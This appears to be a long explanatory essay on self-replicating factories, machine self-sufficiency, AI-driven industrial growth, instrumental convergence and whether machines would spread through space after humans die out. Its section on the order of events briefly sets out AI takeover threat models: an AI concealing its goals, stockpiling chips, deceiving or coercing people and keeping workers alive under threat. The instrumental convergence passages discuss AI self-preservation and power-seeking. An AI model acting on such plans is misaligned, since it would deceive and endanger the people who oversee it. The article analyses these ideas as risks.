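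The controller has the constructor build a new set of the first three parts from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same. If the description had to include a complete description of itself, that one would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the constructor follow the description as instructions and the copier duplicate it without interpreting it. Biologists later discovered that living cells use DNA in both ways.

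The proof settles the logic but assumes that finished parts are lying around. An industrial version must dig its parts out of the ground.

NASA studied this question at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a few technical papers had begun to mention self-replicating robots by the time of the study, and that the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters."

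The team's design starts with a 100-ton "seed" landed on the Moon. Robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful materials, one section of the factory makes parts, and another assembles them into machines. Solar panels supply the power. In about a year, the seed would produce a second factory, and the two could then produce two more. NASA's abstract for *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) also describes the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so people would still have had a role in running it.

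Closure is the share of such a system's parts and materials that it can make from local resources. The team considered 90 to 96% realistic, with the rest coming from Earth. They argued that full closure was plausible, but acknowledged that proving it would mean listing every screw, spring and washer in the factory and showing that the factory could make each one. They also urged NASA to begin a laboratory demonstration immediately and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but neither happened.

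A rival design from the same year was smaller and faster. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-ton lunar installation built around a six-ton chemical plant. Every three months, the plant would process 60 tons of material into aluminium, iron, silicon and oxygen. A machine shop would use these to build another plant, another machine shop and another mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) within 90 days.

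### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a factory has closure $c$, so that a share $1-c$ of the mass of everything it builds must come from a fixed stock of imported parts $S$. When the stock is gone, production stops, so total output can't exceed

$$M_{\max}=\frac{S}{1-c}$$

Ten tonnes of imported parts would allow the following:

| Closure | Most that the factory can build | Equivalent in 100-tonne factories |
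|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33 tonnes | A third of one |
| 96% | 250 tonnes | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 tonnes | 100 |
| 100% | No limit from imports | No limit from imports |

Raising closure from 96% to 99.9% multiplies the output by forty, but a 100-tonne factory that doubles every year still runs out of imports during the seventh year instead of the second. Growth can continue indefinitely only at full closure.

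Even an economy that had stopped growing would use up its stock of imported parts. If a tenth of a 1,000-tonne factory wears out each year, at 96% closure it needs four tonnes of imports a year to stay the same size, so a ten-tonne stock would last two and a half years. Recovering imported parts from broken machines would make the stock last longer, perhaps a lot longer, but some machines will have broken because those parts failed.

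Mass is also a misleading measure of how difficult it is to replace supplies from Earth. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* lists the inputs for a proposed space factory that would have built large structures, mainly from lunar material. Only 4,900 of the roughly 150,000 tons (3.3%) had to come from Earth. Most of that was parts for klystrons (vacuum tubes that produce microwaves) and for voltage converters, both too difficult to make in space. The rest was plastic tape, foaming agents and 21 tons of dopants. Dopants are traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties, so the factory's 27,000 tons of silicon for solar cells would have been useless without them.

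Advanced chips are probably the hardest parts to make. A machine that prints the finest circuits weighs over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's seed factory, and contains over 100,000 parts. A lunar factory could use much cruder chips, as spacecraft did for decades, or import good ones, since a chip weighs only a few grams. Importing works well while companies on Earth can supply the chips, but once the Earth is uninhabitable, its chip factories would also have to run without people.

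Later designs start with low closure and try to raise it. Philip Metzger and colleagues modelled this in 2013. According to the abstract in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), they found that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about twenty years, could grow into an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. On faster assumptions, it could reach 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. The first machines make crude tools and rely on imports for the difficult parts, and each generation makes more of what the next one needs. People operate the equipment from Earth until the robots can work alone, so if those people died ten years in, the project would probably fail. Metzger and colleagues call their modelling simple.

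Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small spacecraft around current and near-term technology, and estimated that it could replicate 70% of its mass. They think such probes would pay off on missions that need more than about a dozen of them. Their more cautious target is telling, since forty years earlier NASA's team had hoped for 96%. (Whether a probe would copy its instructions faithfully is another matter.)

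The Earth as a whole already has full closure, because the world economy makes everything it uses. But that production depends on human labour, which cannot be stockpiled for use after people are gone.

### An industrial explosion?

If robots could replace that labour, they could grow from the existing mines, factories and power grids, a far larger base than any lunar seed. Some AI forecasters call the result an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories, the factories build robots, and the economy keeps doubling. These forecasters expect it to happen in three stages.

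In the first stage, people still do the physical work, while AI systems direct them. If this doubles what each worker produces, triples what firms get from their workers through better management, and doubles the number of manual workers, output rises roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, and their number doesn't depend on the size of the human population. In the third, the machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build.

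US manufacturing gives a rough estimate of the pace of the second stage. In 2022, manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to about one year. Growth in the third stage is usually compared with that of animal populations. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

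The forecasters also expect growth to speed up with experience. On one typical assumption, the cost of building robots halves after every three doublings, which halves the time each later doubling takes. If the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. These times add up to six years, at which point output would be infinite. That is impossible, so physical limits must stop the growth at some level, but we can't work out that level from this assumption. Industrial heat would be one limit on Earth.

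I would trust the estimate for the second stage to within a factor of several at best.

Manufacturing output includes food, medicines and fuel, which don't build factories, and the calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Growth is also limited by whichever essential input is slowest to expand. If robots double every year but new mines and chip factories take five years to build, robot production will soon run short of metal and chips. Defenders reply that economies have usually got around shortages by using other materials or using less. That is true of the last two centuries, but it hasn't been tested in an economy that doubles every year.

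Flies and rats are a doubtful guide for a different reason. They breed quickly because they eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, so their closure, as the term is used for space factories, is low. Algae are a better example, since some double within a day on little more than light, air, water and minerals. But algae make only more algae, whereas a machine economy must also make furnaces, cables and rockets.

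### What companies are building in 2026

Some of this is now in business plans. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac reported in August that Musk had told investors to expect lunar factories with mostly robotic workers "faster than you think." The factories would build satellites that carry computing power into space. Mother Jones reported in October that construction had begun in Texas on Terafab, a huge chip factory planned by Tesla and SpaceX.

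| Project | What exists | What the companies have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Starship rocket | A vehicle in test flights, one of which released 20 satellites | A million tons to orbit a year, and perhaps ten million |
| Lunar satellite factories | No factory on the Moon | Largely robotic factories, with power from the lunar surface |
| Large-scale orbital computing | A large network of communications satellites | Computing in space on a scale that Musk compares to 1,000 Earth economies |
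| Terafab | A construction site | Chips for cars, humanoid robots, SpaceX and xAI, with output worth at least $1 trillion |

Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon isn't ludicrous, and noted that NASA plans a permanent base there by 2032, with a nuclear reactor. He said the main reason to launch from the Moon is the cost of fuel. Fuel is a small part of a launch's cost, but the Moon's weaker gravity allows a much smaller rocket. SpaceX lost $542 million on its space business in the quarter and $1.257 billion on AI. Musk also has a long record of missing his own deadlines.

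Even if every project succeeded, the result would not necessarily be self-sufficient. A lunar factory that gets its chips from Texas would stop running after Texas stopped making them. The companies have good reasons to cut the number of workers they need, but little commercial reason to make the Moon independent of the Earth.

### The order of events

The machines can carry on after people die out only if they are self-sufficient by then. Otherwise they will stop too, though some may take years to do so.

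An AI with long-term goals therefore has a reason to keep people alive for now. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also be destroying itself. It might believe it could run the supply chain alone, but it would be risking everything on skills it had never tested. Testing them first would also be risky, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

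A reader objected that the article doesn't consider the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. An AI could stockpile chips and run them gently, or keep a workforce of people alive under threat. Cotra also thinks an AI might deceive or force people into building what it needs. The argument therefore suggests that humanity as a whole would survive for a time, but people could still lose control.

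*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate, records a more optimistic version. If superintelligence arrives before machines can maintain themselves, it will still depend on human infrastructure. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would die out, but some people would survive. This argument holds up reasonably well for a gradual collapse caused by AI, because the cause would disappear along with the AI. It holds up less well for an engineered virus, which needs no electricity once released. An AI might also misjudge its own abilities, or not care whether it survived.

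*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the optimistic version mathematically. When only people can restore AI systems after a shock, a shrinking human population repairs fewer of them. AI then declines relative to people and does them less harm, and the human population never reaches zero. This limit does not apply to an AI that can restore itself. In another model, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. Both results rest on assumptions about how people and AI affect each other, not on data. In both models, AI self-sufficiency removes a protection that people now have without any effort.

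If a catastrophe unrelated to AI causes human extinction, whether machines outlast people depends on whether they become self-sufficient first. Suppose such an extinction is certain within the next hundred years and equally likely in each year. The chance that machines outlast people is then 90% if they become self-sufficient in year 10, as Cotra's forecast roughly implies, and 50% if they do so in year 50, which is Lee's median.

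If people died out through infertility, the last generation would have about eighty years left, which is longer than Lee's median, but they might not choose to spend that time making machines self-sufficient.

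## Why would machines without people expand into space, and what could stop them?

A machine economy could sustain itself without growing, or grow without leaving Earth. Whether it expands into space depends mostly on the machines' goals. Nobody can observe those goals yet, so arguments for and against expansion rest on assumptions about them. The main relevant evidence is that astronomers have seen no sign of such expansion elsewhere.

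The simplest reason for machines to expand would be that people had instructed them to. If the owners of a lunar factory set it to keep building and launching satellites, and then died, it might carry on because its instructions included no condition for stopping. It could do this without judging whether expansion was a good idea. More general arguments are meant to show that machines would spread even without such instructions.

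### Means that suit almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel both need energy and hardware, and neither can pursue its goal after being switched off. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

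Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the idea in 2012. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that it combines two claims. The first is that things like resources would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. You can accept the first claim without the second. Twice the income would make it easier for almost everyone to get what they want, but most people don't take a second job, because it would take up their time.

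Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply the idea to space in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, explicitly assuming that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that values happiness could use extra matter and energy to support more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could use them for computing and storage. They allow an exception for things that are valuable only when the whole civilisation can share them. In that case, settling very distant galaxies adds little, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut those galaxies off.

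This would make machines expand only if their goal has no upper limit and distant matter can help them pursue it, even after a long delay. Proving as many theorems as possible might be such a goal, but keeping a particular reservoir full is not.

Ćirković had earlier proposed a more specific motive in *Forecast for the Next Eon*. He conjectured that intelligent communities tend to maximise their total number of observer-moments (brief stretches of someone's experience), because they need these for any other goal. He called the conjecture highly uncertain. It would give no motive to machines that had no experiences and didn't care about anyone else's.

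Philosophers have recently examined instrumental convergence more closely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studied what rational agents would choose if their desires were random. He found some biases, including towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. An agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is the best option only 29% of the time, rather than the 33% it would be without a bias.

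Biases like this make some choices more common across many possible agents, but they don't reliably predict what any one agent will choose. It also isn't clear whether this bias favors expanding into space or staying on Earth, since sending out a probe that spends centuries unsupervised and keeping everything on one planet both leave a lot to chance.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a mining AI is already almost certain to meet its target, a second mine on an asteroid might raise its chance of success by a billionth, and it's debatable whether that promotes the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, an AI could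 abandon a ten-thousand-year plan halfway through without reasoning badly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related point, that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to wipe people out. But the case for expansion after people are gone needs a weaker premise than the case for takeover, because nobody owns the asteroids or would fight for them. Even a mild preference for more resources might be enough.

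Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek power. He doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A single AI in charge of all the industry left on an Earth without people would be close to that position, unlike any of a thousand rival systems.

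### Backups

An agent might also expand for safety. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that any civilisation with autonomous space industry would have good reason to put copies of itself around other stars. Ivliev is an independent researcher, and his paper offers a hypothesis with rough estimates. His condition is

$$pV>c$$

where $p$ is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation with no backup elsewhere, $V$ is the value it places on its survival and its knowledge, and $c$ is the cost of the backups. He thinks $c$ is so small that almost any risk would justify paying it.

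Ivliev's example, a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much sunlight as falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. But nobody knows how to fit an industry into 10 kilograms, and NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory weighed 100 tons. Something that heavy would need ten thousand times the energy to reach the same speed, or about six hours of humanity's present power use, before counting losses and the fuel to slow down. That would still be a small share of the energy available to a large machine economy.

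The inequality's bigger weakness is that it treats a backup as a perfect cure. A fairer version would be

$$(p-p')V>c+r$$

where $p'$ is the chance of losing everything despite the backups, and $r$ is the expected harm from the backups themselves. Copies that nobody supervises could become rivals. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that unrestrained self-replicating probes could infect the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that a careful AI would limit replication, which helps if the limits hold.

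Safety also requires few backups. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system can have some chance of lasting forever even if its number of copies grows only logarithmically with time. Suppose each site has a one-in-ten chance of failing in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors rebuild it. The network starts with two sites and adds two more whenever its age grows tenfold, so it has 4 sites after 1,000 years and 16 after a billion. The chance that all the sites will ever fail in the same century is about 10.5%, and most of that risk falls in the first thousand years.

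The Galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, so machines that spread only for safety would leave nearly all of them untouched. Some of the sixteen sites could even be in the Solar System, although one disaster involving the Sun might destroy all of those at once. The redundancy argument can apply to an agent acting alone, but it supports only a small, scattered presence, so machines would need another motive to fill the Galaxy.

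### One expander is enough

Even if most machines stayed at home, a few might not. If $N$ agents decide independently, and each has a chance $q$ of expanding, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

When $q$ is 1%, this comes to 1% for one agent, 63% for a hundred and 99.996% for a thousand. Ivliev applies the same reasoning to alien civilisations, since it is a very strong assumption that all of them would refuse to expand if their values differ. Selection then increases the expanders' share of all machines over time. A machine that stays put occupies one place, while one that copies itself may occupy thousands, so most machines could eventually descend from a rare type.

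A million copies of one AI model, with the same training and instructions, would probably make the same choice, so they should count as closer to one agent than to a million. If people left behind ten separately designed systems, the chance that at least one would expand would be only about 10%, however many copies of each were running. A system that tried to expand would also need its own mines, factories and rockets, or the cooperation of whoever controls them.

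Some reasons against expansion could easily keep one agent at home, but they would keep a whole population there only if they applied to every independent agent.

### Machines with no wish to go

Some machines might stop operating because nobody asks them for anything. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects falling birth rates to end humanity gradually. In his main projection, fertility levels off at about 1.35 children per woman, and about 10,000 people are left around the year 3000. The Earth would still be habitable, but the machines would be in much the same position as if it weren't. He expects them to remain tools and to stop operating after the last person dies, because they would no longer be needed.

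Machines can keep running when nobody needs them. A hydroelectric turbine with no customers turns until something breaks or a safety system shuts it down. An AI that only answers requests would do nothing once the requests ended, but a self-sufficient economy couldn't consist only of such systems, because some would already need standing instructions to mine materials and to repair and replace equipment. AI that only answers requests is therefore relevant mostly to the outcome in which all the machines stop.

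Standing orders limited to maintenance could keep machines on Earth, but the whole population would stay only if every independent system had such limits. Dougan connects expansion with machine consciousness, but a machine could follow an order to build more factories without being conscious.

Other machines might have goals that they can fully satisfy. An AI told to make a million solar panels could make them and stop. A common reply is that it could never be quite certain of success, so it might gather more resources to check its count and guard the panels. But if it prefers to avoid effort at all, at some point another inspection won't be worthwhile. A limited goal therefore seems a believable reason for one agent to stay at home. Sandberg and colleagues think stay-at-home civilisations might be common, but note that they wouldn't prevent others from expanding, and that staying at home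 is risky if expansionists are around.

Impatience could have a similar effect. A discount rate measures how much less an agent values a reward for each year of waiting. At 1% a year, a reward that arrives in 1,000 years is worth

$$\frac{1}{1.01^{1000}}\approx\frac{1}{21{,}000}$$

of the same reward today. A project with that delay would have to return about 21,000 times its cost just to break even. The same rate would hardly affect a project in the Solar System.

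| Project, counting only the delay before it pays off | Delay | Share of the reward's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid mine | 5 years | 95% |
| The nearest star at 10% of light speed | 42 years | 66% |
| The nearest star at 1% of light speed | 424 years | 1.5% |
| A more distant star | 1,000 years | 0.005% |

An impatient machine economy might therefore fill the Solar System and stop. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to be more patient. Such civilisations would face fewer dangers, so a delayed reward would be more certain to arrive, and a mind that runs on a computer could pause itself until it did. Discounting future rewards also can't stop expansion by a population whose members differ in patience, because impatient agents would leave the distant projects to patient ones.

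Smart's transcension hypothesis, as Ivliev describes it, holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, putting their effort into ever denser and more efficient computing and losing interest in settling other stars. Ivliev also discusses Sergey Popov, who argues that AI might make a civilisation's decisions rational enough to rule out expansion for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies to both that such civilisations might still want a few backups that take few resources. That seems right, though a few backups would be compatible with most of what Smart predicts. The inward turn would have to be universal to explain why no civilisation expanded, and that is much harder to believe than that one AI might prefer computing to travel.

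### A ban, or a long wait

If one AI or an alliance of AIs controlled all the launch sites and factories, it could stop a whole population of machines from expanding by banning self-replicating probes. Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilisations might enforce such a ban on their own members and on younger civilisations nearby. The ban would work even against thousands of agents with different goals, as long as none of them could evade it.

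An authority that banned expansion might itself decide to expand, and its ban would have to last. If the ban had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a thousand years and would almost certainly collapse within ten thousand. Policing other planets would also require machines on or near them, so enforcement could be a limited form of expansion.

Machines might also wait for the universe to cool. Erasing one bit of information and releasing the heat into surroundings at temperature $T$ takes at least

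$$E=kT\ln 2$$

of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Empty space is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it should reach its final temperature of roughly $3\times10^{-30}$ K, and a joule would then pay for about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that alien civilisations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through the warm season. On their figures, the mass of the Earth alone could eventually power more computing than the whole observable universe could if someone burned it today. That might satisfy a patient agent with modest aims.

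In the aestivation hypothesis, civilisations expand before they sleep to secure their raw materials, then leave machines to guard them. A civilisation that slept before expanding could wake to find that someone else had taken them.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool. A computer has to get rid of the disorder that its errors create, but it can put that disorder into ordinary matter that has not yet settled to an even temperature, such as two bodies at different temperatures, instead of sending it into empty space. Each bit of order lost there lets the computer erase one bit, however warm space is. A civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the order in it. Bennett and colleagues conclude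 that the cooling universe is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

### What an empty sky can tell us

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Most estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy are around ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If civilisations were common and their machines usually spread, some should have reached us by now. Astronomers have surveyed about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

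Dougan takes the absence of machine colonisers as evidence that machines don't become conscious and that they stop when their makers die out. But we would also see no colonisers if there had been almost no civilisations to build them. If $N$ is the expected number of earlier civilisations whose machines could have reached us or been visible to us, and $q$ is the share whose machines expand, then the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-Nq}$, assuming the civilisations arise independently.

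| Expected earlier civilisations ($N$) | Silence if 0.01% expand | Silence if 1% expand | Silence if 50% expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost certain | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | Almost impossible |
| 10,000 | 37% | Almost impossible | Almost impossible |

We have seen no sign of machine expansion, so $N$ and $q$ can't both be large. Dougan's explanation is needed only if civilisations are common, and then machines must stop extremely reliably. If there were 10,000 civilisations and machines stopped in 99% of them, there would still be about a hundred expansions for us to notice.

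*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows why $N$, the number of civilisations in the galaxy, could easily be tiny. In its toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If all nine take the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. If the factors vary over their whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

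Their full model uses estimates of the real uncertainties, which are enormous for the origin of life. Before taking the silence into account, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. The silence raises this to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they include. On this analysis, the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, because it can lower the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of up to $10^{37}$, but the estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of at most about two.

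That result depends partly on their assumptions about the later stages. They assumed that between 1% and 100% of civilisations become detectable, and they acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this share were radically uncertain. A tendency for machines to stop when their makers die would lower the share. Someone who thought it might be as low as one in a trillion would have to treat the silence as evidence about machines too.

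Machines might also have spread without our noticing. Ivliev expects small probes that lie dormant for long periods and use little energy. Surveys that look for waste heat from whole galaxies would miss them, and nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly enough to rule them out.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that an empty sky fits a universe with many expanding civilisations. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the region it holds, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their argument starts from how early humans appeared. If life needs $n$ very unlikely steps to reach our stage, its chance of completing them within time $T$ grows as $T^n$. With six steps, twice the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should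 then appear much later than we did, around stars that outlast the Sun. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because once they fill the universe, no unclaimed space is left for new civilisations to arise in.

The model also has to explain why we don't see other expanding civilizations. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light, its light would reach us after a billion years and its machines after two billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. We could see it coming for a billion years. At 90% of light speed, that window shrinks to about 110 million years, so observers the machines haven't yet reached will usually see nothing. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed don't fit well with the fact that we see no such civilizations.

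This can't be evidence that machines do expand, because the model assumes that some civilisations do. It does undermine the argument that, because we see no sign of aliens, their machines must have stopped. It also implies that quiet civilisations, including any whose machines stopped, are rare unless very few of them turn grabby. On the model's middle estimate, more than 10,000 quiet civilisations must arise for each grabby one before we should expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy. In a Twitter poll by one of the team, the median answer gave humanity about a 40% chance of becoming grabby, or a ratio of about 2.5 to one. If that ratio held for civilisations in general, the expected number of earlier civilisations in our galaxy would be less than 1/4,000, and we could learn almost nothing from their absence about what machines do after their makers die.

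## How much further and longer could a civilisation go in space than on Earth?

Machines that never left the Earth would have perhaps two billion years before the brightening Sun removed the oceans. They could last far longer around other stars. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord expects new stars to keep forming for between one and 100 trillion years. Baum and colleagues estimate that all starlight will end in about $10^{14}$ years, or 50,000 times the oceans' remaining lifetime. Matter itself may fall apart after about $10^{36}$ years if protons decay, though no experiment has yet observed this. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilisation can last for ever if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, but they expect the death of the stars to matter sooner.

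The difference in size is much greater than the difference in duration. The Earth intercepts about $2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight. By Ord's figures, the Sun gives off two billion times that much power, the Milky Way gives off 100 billion times as much as the Sun, and all the galaxies that a signal from Earth could still reach together give off a billion times as much as the Milky Way.

### What makes it easier for machines

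Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out in *Eternity in six hours* that a spaceship carrying several human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe. But it would weigh thousands of tons and accelerate slowly, and its passengers would have to get along. On arrival, they would need breathable air. Baum and colleagues mention terraforming, which means giving another world a habitable atmosphere, and note that AI or uploaded minds might not need it. Machines could live on asteroids instead.

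A probe would also have to survive a very long trip. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach it. It could be switched off for nearly all of that time, but it would still have to work at the end, and no spacecraft has yet run for even a century. Ord suggests tough construction, self-repair and spare copies.

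Machines can also tolerate a much harder launch. At 1 g, the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface, a launcher would need a track about 0.15 light years long to bring a ship to half the speed of light. That is nearly 10,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 g, which would shorten the track to roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (That is still quite a track.)

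### Mercury, dismantled

Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be to settle every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart, turn it into solar collectors and use the power to fire probes directly at millions or billions of galaxies. Each probe coasts, brakes, lands and builds copies of itself. They call this exploratory engineering, meaning designs that fit known physics but nobody can build yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task. A self-sufficient machine economy would already nearly meet the second assumption.

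Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power launches material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material becomes collectors weighing just under four kilograms per square metre, and each batch takes five years to process and install. At these rates, and in full sunlight, the first square kilometre produces nearly 700 more in five years. Six rounds of this growth would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation takes 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

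Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes, so there is plenty available. The pace is more doubtful. A 700-fold increase every five years means doubling about every six months, and the calculation assumes there will always be enough diggers, furnaces and launchers to use the power. If the collectors doubled only every two years, about as fast as US manufacturing could grow if it produced only more manufacturing capacity, the job would take about 110 years. That delay is still negligible compared with the length of the journeys that follow.

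Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes, converting half of the energy into motion. The physics is standard, but Armstrong and Sandberg don't work out the launcher in detail. They suggest using lasers or particle beams to avoid a long barrel.

### The probes

The payload is a "replicator", the part that copies itself after landing. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their main argument is that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. But an acorn grows in soil and air that suit it, and the oak makes acorns rather than solar collectors and rockets. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the mass of a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

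Braking is harder than launching, because the probe must carry its own fuel. The equation for a rocket close to the speed of light is

$$\frac{\Delta v}{c}=\tanh\left(\frac{u}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket has to lose, $c$ is the speed of light, $u$ is the effective speed of the exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the masses before and after braking. For their fission rocket, $u$ is about 4% of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, it must start about a million times heavier than it finishes, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. From 80% of the speed of light the ratio is a trillion, and the probe would weigh 32 million tonnes. Faster probes therefore need fusion or antimatter.

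| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest reach, in today's distances | 4.0 billion light years | 7.6 billion light years | 13.3 billion light years |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
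| The same with 500-ton replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The fusion version takes the six hours of the title.

The rocket equation and the energy totals rest on known physics, but the rocket designs rest on rather optimistic engineering assumptions. The fission rocket is assumed to extract 90% of the theoretical energy of its fuel and to burn its own structure as it goes, until only the replicator is left. But a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs far more than 30 grams of it, so something else would have to finish the braking. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a magnetic sail, which would push against the target galaxy's magnetic field, though they leave it out of their totals. Each antimatter probe would need kilograms of antimatter, and physicists have so far made less than a millionth of a gram.

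The 500-ton fallback is also weaker than it looks in the table. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, Mercury contains only enough uranium for a few thousand of these heavy fission probes, and sending them to all 116 million galaxies would take tens of thousands of times more. A few thousand might still be enough, since each could build an industry in its new galaxy and launch more, but the expansion would take longer and reach fewer galaxies.

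Dust is the other weak point. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

$$R=e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ is the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ is the density of dangerous specks. With a cross-section of one square centimetre, $R$ is about 31 for the most distant galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Because $\rho$ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise 31 to about 700 trillion. They warn that it could be hard even to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their formula alone gives a milder result, because with that much dust, two or three probes would still be enough for a galaxy 300 million light years away.

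### What is still within reach

Space between distant galaxies is stretching, so some are already too far away for even light from the Earth ever to reach them. The region we can still influence, which Ord calls the affectable universe, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the currently observable universe.

A ship that kept a steady speed of half the speed of light could cover half of that radius, or 8.2 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes get only half as far because they coast, so the expansion of space slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord's ships, by contrast, stop along the way and speed up again.

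About three galaxies slip out of reach every year. That sounds alarming, but it is only one part in five billion.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
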